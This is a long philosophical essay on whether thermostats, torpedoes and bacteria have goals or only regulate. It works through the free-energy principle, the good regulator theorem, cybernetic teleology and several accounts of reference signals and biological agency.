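The inside can carry information about the outside because both depend on the boundary. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give an example in which the internal, boundary and external states are one number each. In their example, the internal and external states both average −1 when the boundary state is 2. They therefore say that the inside appears to infer the outside.

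Free energy is a statistical quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, and in the exact version of the theory the two are equal. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) says that any random system that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states moves, on average, down the slope of its surprise. A system with more than one dimension may also circle at constant surprise. The bead illustrates only the downhill movement, because Friston and colleagues say the full principle applies straightforwardly only to larger things with their own internal dynamics.

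The next step is mostly a choice of words. Friston and colleagues interpret low surprise as high value, because a thing's probable states are by definition characteristic of it. Da Costa and colleagues describe systems that preserve a "target steady-state". In active inference, the theory of action that accompanies the principle, predictions also serve as preferences. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) uses the two terms interchangeably and describes action as reducing the mismatch between these predictions and sensory input. *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* includes a glossary in which "prediction" corresponds to "reference level" in Powers's theory.

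If that glossary applied to everything with a steady state, there would be no distinction between regulation and control. The room with the constant heater would have a reference of 17 °C because that is its most probable temperature. Da Costa and colleagues say that the active part of a boundary can be seen as performing PID control. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) adds that the methods engineers use to build adaptive systems implement the same kind of dynamics.

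This description has the same fault as the rewritten equations. The bead has an "expectation" even though it has no reference. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room settles at 18.5 °C, the room's least surprising temperature is 18.5 °C, so the thermostat's "expectation" differs from its reference.

### A useful description

Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and say it can't be falsified as a mathematical statement. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which helps us simulate a ball's flight but not learn how to throw one. The principle yields a testable theory only when combined with a specific model of what some system expects.

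One of their simulations includes such a model. A jointed arm obeys Newton's laws, but its internal states work on the false assumption that a series of points attracts its finger, one after another. The internal states use this assumption to predict what the arm should sense, and the joints exert forces that reduce the difference between the predicted and the sensed movement. The finger traces something like handwriting. The glossary does apply here, and the arm controls its movement in the strict sense, because the prediction is a separate state, the simulation compares it with a measurement, and changing the prediction would change what the arm writes.

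So a system can encode its expectations, and brains may well do so. But this is a claim about mechanism, and having a steady state does not establish it. Friston and colleagues ask whether describing the average motion as inference is just "teleological window-dressing". They answer that a thing's most likely path is also the path of a Bayesian filter, a method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data, and that this makes the description more than "as if". The mathematical match may be exact, but an exact match does not show that the thing works by inference. The room heated by a tank of warm water also matched the thermostat's equation exactly.

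They also ask what separates "candle flames and concierges", and suggest that living things may be the "precise" ones, with little randomness in their motion. Precision doesn't help identify controllers, because reducing the bead's noise from 2 to 0.2 narrows its typical spread from 1 micrometre to 0.1 but adds no comparator.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, offer a more helpful distinction between being a model and having one. They think Watt's governor *is* a model of its surroundings from an outside observer's viewpoint, whereas a brain that generates and corrects predictions is better described as *having* a model. They suggest that we are justified in saying a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions. They regard the difference as one of degree.

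### Pendulums and people

In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) objects that the principle reduces the autonomy of living things to a stability shared by "pendulums and people alike". She argues that if returning to a stable state were enough for agency and intentions, they would be "either everywhere, or nowhere at all".

Nave traces the problem to Ashby, who wrote in 1962 that every machine "selects" a state as it goes to equilibrium. His simplest examples were a pendulum hanging straight down and a cube resting on one face. Ashby wanted to remove purpose from biology, but Nave says many of his successors use the same kind of stability to bring it back.

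*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) points to another passage from the same year, in which Ashby imagined letting a large system settle, cutting it in two and calling one part "organism" and the other "environment". The "organism" would then seem remarkably good at surviving whatever the "environment" did to it. Friston and colleagues accept a similar symmetry in their equations, where we can swap inside and outside and say that the environment tracks the organism. We can't swap a thermostat and its room in this way, because only the thermostat has a dial for setting the temperature.

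Nave's main contrast, however, is between a bacterium and the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, rather than between regulation and control. The centre holds the power lines at 400 kilovolts, and when demand rises it can tell a power station in Snowdonia to release water stored near a mountain top. Because it has a target and acts on departures from it, the centre is a controller on the strict definition. Its wires and transistors stay intact if the power fails and can start again when it returns, whereas a bacterium without energy falls apart. According to New Books Network's summary, her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) likewise argues that feedback and stability cannot explain organisms, which are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves.

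Nave considers two replies. The first is that people differ from pendulums in the complexity of their predictions, which can cover distant and merely possible events. She answers that this makes life a matter of degree and abandons the idea that only living things really have purposes. The second appeals to special kinds of steady state, such as the daily cycle of body temperature, but she does not think it succeeds either. Neither reply would preserve the distinction between regulation and control, because a rhythm does not require a reference signal.

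Di Paolo and colleagues add that a crystal also persists but does not produce itself. Their deeper objection is that the principle assumes a fixed steady state, whereas organisms acquire new norms as they develop. In the steady-state description, even turning a thermostat's dial replaces one set of expectations with another, and the description leaves out what made the change.

They do not claim to have proved that the principle could never accommodate such changes, and they accept that free-energy models can be useful for particular data. A newer version of the principle describes typical paths through time and does not need a steady state, which answers part of their objection. But a typical path, like a typical position, is not a reference signal.

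### One thermostat, two descriptions

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, describes a thermostat in the ordinary way, as feedback control, and in the language of active inference, in which the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true.

To compare the two descriptions, Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's mechanism sticks, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats share one heater. Suppose one dial is at 18 °C and the other at 20 °C. The heater runs only below 18 °C if it needs a signal from both thermostats, and below 20 °C if a signal from either is enough. These answers follow directly from the references and comparators. Someone who started from two conflicting "predictions" would probably have to work out what the heater does before saying what the pair predicts.

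Byrnes accepts that the brain's cortex makes predictions, but he distinguishes explicit prediction, as in a weather-forecasting computer, from the implicit kind attributed to thermostats. The computer produces a signal now that is meant to approximate a later one. He also notes that we can want something without expecting it. A thermostat whose room always settles below the dial setting is a mechanical version of this.

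His last main point is that the two directions of fit need different methods of learning, even if one equation covers both. The result of a failed prediction shows what one should have predicted, but nothing shows what one should have done instead of a failed action.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that the principle is a general framework, not a rival to control theory, and that control theory suits engineered devices better than brains. Its main evidence is DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play a version of Pong within five minutes when they received feedback on their actions. The reply argues that this result would be hard to understand without active inference. It also criticizes Byrnes for never defining explicit and implicit prediction, but he does define explicit prediction.

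The reply describes goals as "just beliefs about the future" but concedes that the free energy principle covers only beliefs about the present. Active inference adds beliefs about the future. The reply calls the usual step from the principle to active inference unconvincing, and treats active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. This concession largely removes the threat to the distinction between regulation and control. If preferences are an extra assumption, a steady state does not supply them, so we have no reason to attribute any to the bead.

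### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If this were true, regulators might contain more than they seem to, perhaps including a reference.

The heater with the outdoor thermometer shows what the theorem means by a model, because it matches each outdoor temperature with the amount of heat that brings the room to 20 °C. In the theorem, the best regulators are those that make the outcome as predictable as possible. A heater that tossed a coin to choose between two identical elements would do equally well, but it would be needlessly complicated. The simplest of the best regulators always respond to the same situation in the same way. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) expresses this as a fixed mapping from the system's states to the regulator's, and "model" here means only that mapping.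 In the theorem, a heater that always brought the room to 35 °C would be as good a regulator as one that always brought it to 20 °C, because the outcome would be just as predictable.

The theorem also proves less than its title claims, because it covers only the simplest of the good regulators. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in the real world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts the theorem and agrees that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature, but denies that such a model is enough for agency or norms. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) proposes Daisyworld,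 which has no reference signal, as a candidate good regulator.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use different definitions to prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. At each time step, the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses a "good set" G of acceptable combinations of agent and environment states. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once inside.

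For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C or below, switches it off at 21 °C or above, and leaves it alone at 20 °C. The observer accepts anything from 18 to 22 °C. The pair can then cycle forever through the four combinations that make up R: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

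In each of its states, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with that state. When the thermostat is "on", it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is "off", 20 or 21 °C. When the heater is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21 °C. A reading of 21 °C rules out 20, and the thermostat switches to "off", whose belief includes 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always fit the evidence in this way, although they may be less precise than the evidence allows, and that they always stay within what the observer accepts. In this sense, every good regulator has a model of its environment.

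But the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so can never change its "belief". Similarly, if the room with the constant heater drifts towards 17 °C and the observer accepts anything from 15 to 19 °C, the heater permanently "believes" that the room is in that range. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues expect many interesting systems to lie in between.

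Under the theorem, the constant heater and the thermostat both count as having a model, so having a model in this sense cannot distinguish control from regulation. The theorem also does not identify a reference in either. The good set defines what should happen, and Virgo and colleagues do not expect it to be a physical property of the system. It might come from an engineer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about evolution. The same thermostat is a good regulator for an observer who accepts 18 to 22 °C and for one who accepts 10 to 30 °C, and neither range is its dial setting.

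The theorem doesn't show that references depend only on the observer, either. If someone turns the dial up by 5 degrees, the thermostat stops being a good regulator for 18 to 22 °C and becomes one for 23 to 27 °C, whatever any observer wants. The dial's effect is a fact about the mechanism that an experiment can reveal.

Virgo and colleagues mention that one could make the good set less arbitrary for an organism by including all the states in which the organism still exists. Survival would then set a norm without any signal in the organism having to represent it, as in Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell.

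## From reference signals to goals

A thermostat has a reference signal, but people disagree about whether it therefore has a goal. The modern argument began during the Second World War, with machines that aimed at moving targets.

### Purpose as negative feedback

By the 1940s, teleology, the explanation of things by their ends or purposes, had a bad name in science. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to a Latin treatise of 1728 by the philosopher Christian Wolff. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) blamed teleology's bad reputation on the idea that a goal is a cause that comes after its effect. They rejected that idea but kept the concept of purpose. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, meant to forecast where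 an enemy plane would be by the time a shell got there.

Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately considered only a thing's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A clock is designed for a purpose but is not itself purposeful, because its movement has no final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because someone can fire it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for this kind of behaviour, which made teleology synonymous with control by negative feedback.

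The paper is unclear on whether purposeful behaviour always needs feedback. It classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. But it also suggests that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal has to arrive at some time. The two statements are compatible only if one look before the strike counts as feedback, but a single look does not close a feedback loop.

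Their most striking evidence came from patients with damage to a part of the brain called the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots its target in the same way. This is good evidence that reaching depends on feedback, but it does not show that feedback alone makes behavior purposeful. Their method also ignored internal structure, so they could not have used it to distinguish a room with a thermostat from one that shares a wall with a tank of warm water.

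### Goals that do not exist

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition was far too broad, since we can interpret almost any behaviour as directed to some final condition. Even a clock, for example, runs down and stops at a definite time relative to other events. Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour required a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour would help to bring it about. He also remarked that people can know their own purposes without watching their behaviour, which is a difficulty for the view that a purpose is just a pattern in behaviour.

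Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) continued the debate in the same journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Much of the disagreement was about method. The 1943 paper had insisted that machines and living things be analyzed in the same way, and an observer who records only inputs and outputs never observes a desire.

A more serious objection to the torpedo account is what philosophers call the problem of the missing goal-object. Alchemists spent years looking for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn lead into gold, but no signals from the stone could have guided them because it didn't exist. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama give the newer example of a migratory bird that flies to a breeding ground where it can no longer breed because the climate has changed.

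A reference signal handles the simpler cases, as it did with Romeo. On a day too cold for the heater to keep up, a room may never reach 20 °C, but the heater keeps running because the dial is set to 20 °C.

The torpedo also has a reference, though the 1943 paper did not separate it from the target. Suppose the torpedo steers by the law

turn = K(b − r)

where b is the target's bearing in degrees to the right of the torpedo's nose, r is the bearing it should have, and a positive turn is to the right. With r at 0, the torpedo turns until the target is straight ahead, and hits it. With r at 90, it keeps a stationary target roughly on its right-hand side and travels around it. The target sends out the same sound either way, so the sound cannot determine whether the torpedo hits the target or circles it. The sound supplies the measurement, and r supplies the goal. If the target leaves, the torpedo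 loses the measurement but still has r.

The philosopher's stone is harder to explain, because it is an object and not a value on a scale. But an alchemist could have a test for it, such as whether a stone turns lead into gold, and would stop searching if a stone passed. The test exists now, so it can cause the search even though the philosopher's stone does not exist. It remains unclear how a brain acquires such a test and what makes it a test for the philosopher's stone in particular. A reference signal explains how a goal can affect behavior before anyone has reached it, but not how physical states in general come to represent things.

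### Who sets the standard?

Even if the dial setting is a goal, it may be the goal of the person who turned the dial. Winning approaches this through what he calls a generality problem. In one of his examples, mice have evolved hearing that is especially sensitive to the sound made in flight by their main predator, a hawk. A mutation then makes some hawks nearly silent at that pitch. When a mouse fails to hear one of these hawks, its ears have failed if their function is to detect hawks, but they are working perfectly if their function is to detect sounds of that pitch. The mouse's evolutionary history fits both descriptions. Winning argues that other accounts of biological function have the same problem, because they leave us to choose how general the description should be.

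Winning's solution is to look for something in the system that makes the choice. An enzyme either binds to a molecule or does not, and many small differences between the molecules it binds do not affect binding. It therefore sorts molecules into two classes at a fixed level of detail, without an observer's help. Winning says that the enzyme has a perspective, and stresses that having one does not require a mind.

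Such sorting can set a standard for other parts. He imagines a factory in which some robots do the work and others inspect them, sending any faulty worker for repair. What counts as faulty depends on what the inspectors react to. Some proteins in cells also act as inspectors. They detect misfolded proteins, and when there are too many of these, the cell makes more of the molecules that help with folding.

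He builds his account of control on this. A controller sorts the conditions it meets into classes of its own and responds to each class with a fixed setting of a single quantity. In doing so, it implements a standard for which setting goes with which condition. A light switch is about the simplest example, with two positions and two states of the lamp.

Winning reaches the opposite conclusion about an analog thermostat whose heating varies smoothly with the temperature. Because the thermostat has no classes of its own, he calls it a mere regulator and says that whoever designed, built or installed it does the controlling. He says the same of Watt's governor. He argues that without some such restriction, almost anything would count as a controller. We would have to say, for example, that the sun controls the planets because it keeps them in regular orbits.

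He is surely right that the sun does not control the planets, but in the terms used here it does not regulate them either, although he says it does. If something made the Earth move 1 per cent faster along a circular orbit, the orbit would stretch and the year would become about 11 days longer. The sun's gravity would then hold the Earth in its new orbit just as steadily, and nothing would return it to the old one.

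### Can simple feedback set a norm?

Winning holds that simple negative feedback cannot ground a norm, because someone has to decide how far the variable may stray from its set point before we call the system faulty. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C, nothing in it determines whether a room at 19 °C counts as a malfunction or only a room at 15 °C does.

But a controller can have a standard without having a standard of malfunction, as Winning says elsewhere in the same work. He requires only that certain responses go with certain conditions. If the light switch needs no threshold for malfunction, it seems unfair to require one for the thermostat. A norm can also come in degrees. When the dial is set to 20 °C, 19 °C is too cold and 15 °C is five times as far off. The heater responds in proportion, so nobody has to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable temperatures.

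The remaining demand, for sorting, gives odd results. Suppose a heater delivers 400 watts for each degree the room is below the dial setting. Its output varies smoothly, so on Winning's account it is a mere regulator. If its maker adds a chip that rounds the sensor's reading to the nearest tenth of a degree, the heater sorts temperatures into classes with a fixed output for each, which appears to make it a controller. Yet its output never differs from the original heater's by more than 20 watts. A cheap wall thermostat that only switches on and off would also pass the test, while a more precise one that varies its heat smoothly would fail. Whether a device rounds its readings seems a poor guide to whether it has a standard.

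The comparator determines much of what Winning wants sorting to determine. In the thermostat, it fixes which two signals matter and what difference between them counts as zero, independently of any observer. But we can still describe the thermostat's goal as either a warm room or a certain voltage. When a lamp warms the sensor, the device holds its own reading steady while the room goes cold. Sorting has the same weakness, because we can't tell from an enzyme's classes whether it recognises a particular substance or only a particular shape.

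His claim does hold for feedback without a reference. In the room with the constant heater, any temperature we call correct is our own choice. So simple negative feedback can set a norm in a system that compares a measurement with a reference, but not in one that only regulates.

### Doing something because it is appropriate

If someone leaves a window open in winter, the thermostat runs the heater at full power all afternoon, whereas a person would close the window. In his later paper, Winning calls the thermostat's kind of control closed-ended, because a fixed relation connects its inputs to its outputs and we could in principle write the whole relation down. We usually mean open-ended control when we say a person is in control. An open-ended controller responds appropriately in circumstances nobody could list beforehand, and it chooses its responses because they are appropriate.

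Winning introduces the distinction to guard against empty explanations in biology. Suppose a biologist said that fumarase, an enzyme that takes part in respiration, does whatever would best help respiration, and would react with a different molecule if that were more useful. This would credit the enzyme with something like practical wisdom without explaining how it works. Winning makes the same point about *E. coli*, which becomes less sensitive to changes in the concentration of an attractant as the background concentration rises. A biologist's explanation can include a part that adjusts the sensitivity, but it cannot account for the adjustment by saying that the part does what is best for the cell.

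The distinction may concern explanations more than machines. Winning allows a mechanistic explanation to include guidance by goals if it also shows how the guidance comes about. If neuroscientists one day showed this for the person who closed the window, the person would still have acted appropriately, but "because it was appropriate" would no longer be the full explanation.

He also argues that even if a fixed relation between inputs and outputs were enough for a system to have a norm, that norm would not help explain the mechanism. That seems right, and it applies to reference signals too. The voltage from the dial explains why the heater comes on. Calling the voltage normative describes its role in the loop but does not add a second cause.

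### Guidance from outside

The search for goals has so far been inside the system, but Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, look outside it. They think a thing is goal-directed when a larger structure around it, which they call a field, directs its movement. They recognise goal-directedness by persistence, the thing's return to its path after something knocks it off, and plasticity, its ability to find that path from different starting points.

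Babcock and McShea's main example is the dung beetle, which leaves the dung pile in a straight line with its ball so that other beetles won't steal it. It keeps to its course over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light from the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. They conclude that the beetle's nervous system makes the journey possible but the light guides the beetle. A map wired into the brain would be useless as soon as it failed to match the ground.

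On this view, a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, because the Earth's gravity directs it to the bottom. But it has almost no agency, because agency requires fields inside a thing that direct its parts. A bacterium has some agency, and so does a hurricane, whose rotating winds shape its eye. Babcock and McShea accept the surprising consequence that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient to guide it, although it will eventually starve. They also use "control" very broadly, for any case in which changes in one thing reliably show up as changes in another, which is close to what modulation means here.

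The beetle experiment shows that a goal-directed animal may depend on its surroundings for information about direction, but that information is not yet a goal. A beetle looking for a dung pile and a beetle leaving one can walk under the same sky, so something in each beetle must account for the difference, much as r did in the torpedo. The thermostat fits the theory even less well. The air around it is a larger structure and does affect the sensor, but only by indicating how warm the room is. A small dial sets how warm the room should be, and so directs the temperature of something much larger than itself, whereas in Babcock and McShea's theory the larger thing directs the smaller one inside it.

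### What happens after failure

A rock in a well also cannot fail, because wherever it comes to rest would count as its goal. Barandiaran and Rama point out that this is a problem for every theory that simply equates a goal with the state in which a system ends up. All organisms end up dead, so such a theory would make death their main goal.

They require more, and they look at the whole course of an action. The action must begin in relation to the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it, although bending down to pick it up is goal-directed. While the action continues, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. When the action ends, the outcome must affect what the agent does next. After a success it moves on to something else, and after a failure it adjusts, tries another way or gives up in favour of another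 goal.

Barandiaran and Rama's test case is a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An experimenter hides a toy in place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the experimenter hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant has a real goal, getting the toy, and makes a real error in pursuing it because the habit of going to A gets in the way. Infants correct their course if someone moves the box as they approach it. When they fail to find the toy, they look more at the people around them, and after several more trials they search in B.

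This treatment of failure clearly improves on persistence and plasticity alone. A thermostat with a broken heater keeps calling for heat indefinitely, which resembles what Barandiaran and Rama call blind repetition. But an engineer could build one that switched to a second heater if the room had not warmed after half an hour. If that failed too, it could stop calling for heat, drain the pipes and send the owner a message. This device would nearly meet all their requirements for an action. They would still deny that it had purposes, because its designer or user assigned its goals. They hold that each of an agent's goals belongs to a network of goals and habits that the agent must maintain to remain the agent it is. This condition does more to exclude machines than the three stages of an action do.

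*How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) sets two conditions for an autonomous agent. It must have organisational closure, meaning that interactions among its own parts produce the form of the whole, and it must embody an objective. A whirlpool has closure but no objective, while a thermostat has an objective but lacks closure because a factory assembled its parts. Farnsworth says that so far only organisms have both.

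His idea of an embodied objective is close to a reference signal. He says that in a homeostatic loop, a specific piece of information embodied in the system determines the value the loop maintains. A star, by contrast, settles where the inward pull of gravity balances the outward push of pressure.

He then scores systems by counting levels. A system whose actions depend entirely on outside changes scores 0, one that acts on an inherited set point scores 1, and one that has worked out its own set point scores at least 2. He gives *E. coli* a 1 because the information that governs its swimming came from its parent. That score may be too high if an embodied objective has to be a separate state, because no single molecule represents the resting activity of the bacterium's receptors. If information spread through a structure is enough, a star's mass and composition, which fix its size, would seem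 to qualify too, and the contrast with the star disappears.

### Two systems, several verdicts

The table applies these requirements to a simple thermostat and to *E. coli*. Few of these writers discuss both, so some of the verdicts are extrapolations.

| Requirement | Thermostat | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback from a goal (the 1943 paper) | Meets it | Meets it |
| Desire and belief (Taylor) | Fails | Fails |
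| Its own fixed sorting of conditions into responses | Fails if its heating varies smoothly | Meets it, at least in its enzymes |
| Direction by a larger surrounding field | Unclear | Meets it in a food gradient |
| An action that starts, adjusts and ends in relation to a goal of the agent's own | Fails | Outside the theory's main scope, which is animals with nervous systems |
| Organisational closure and an embodied objective | Fails the first part | Meets both, if an inherited set point is enough |
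| An explicit reference signal | Meets it | Borderline |

These views conflict partly because they address different questions. Saying that a system has an end state means only that it tends to settle somewhere or return there. The room with the constant heater has one, and so does the rock in the well. We can find an end state by disturbing the system and watching what it does.

A system has a goal set in it when some state inside it stands for a value and the system acts on departures from that value. The thermostat, the torpedo and the cells with the engineered circuit that holds a protein at a chosen level all have such goals. Showing that a system has one takes experiments on its parts, as does telling the thermostat from the tank of warm water.

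A goal of this kind does not have to belong to anyone. If a cat knocks the dial to 25 °C while the owners are away, the thermostat works towards 25 °C even though nobody wants that temperature. Winning's answer is that the people who designed or installed the device do the controlling. This does not fit the case well, because although those people explain why the thermostat has a dial, they do not explain why the room is so hot.

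The claim that a system has a goal of its own is stronger, and no single test settles it. One proposed test, that the system must have set the goal itself, would exclude too much, because animals inherit their thresholds for hunger and thirst, and few people would say that a cheetah's hunger therefore belongs to something else. On Farnsworth's scale, setting a goal for oneself ranks above having one.

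Another proposal is that the system must have something to lose. It makes no difference to a thermostat whether the room is warm. But some boilers switch themselves on when the water in them cools to about 5 °C, so that their pipes don't freeze and burst. Such a boiler protects itself by acting on a reference. Barandiaran and Rama would reply that it neither makes nor repairs its parts, and that its designer wanted it to survive. Both points are true, but it isn't obvious why they should matter so much. An organism didn't choose to value its survival either. Self-production does make a difference of scale, because an organism has to keep working to stay in existence, while a boiler is at risk only in frost. This suggests that owning a goal is a matter of degree, and that the boiler owns its goal only very slightly.

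An organism can also have something to lose without having a goal. *E. coli* will die without food, and it swims in a way that usually leads to food, but no one has identified a signal in it that stands for how much food it should have. The need for food is the bacterium's own, but whether it also has the goal of getting food depends on whether its chemistry contains a reference.
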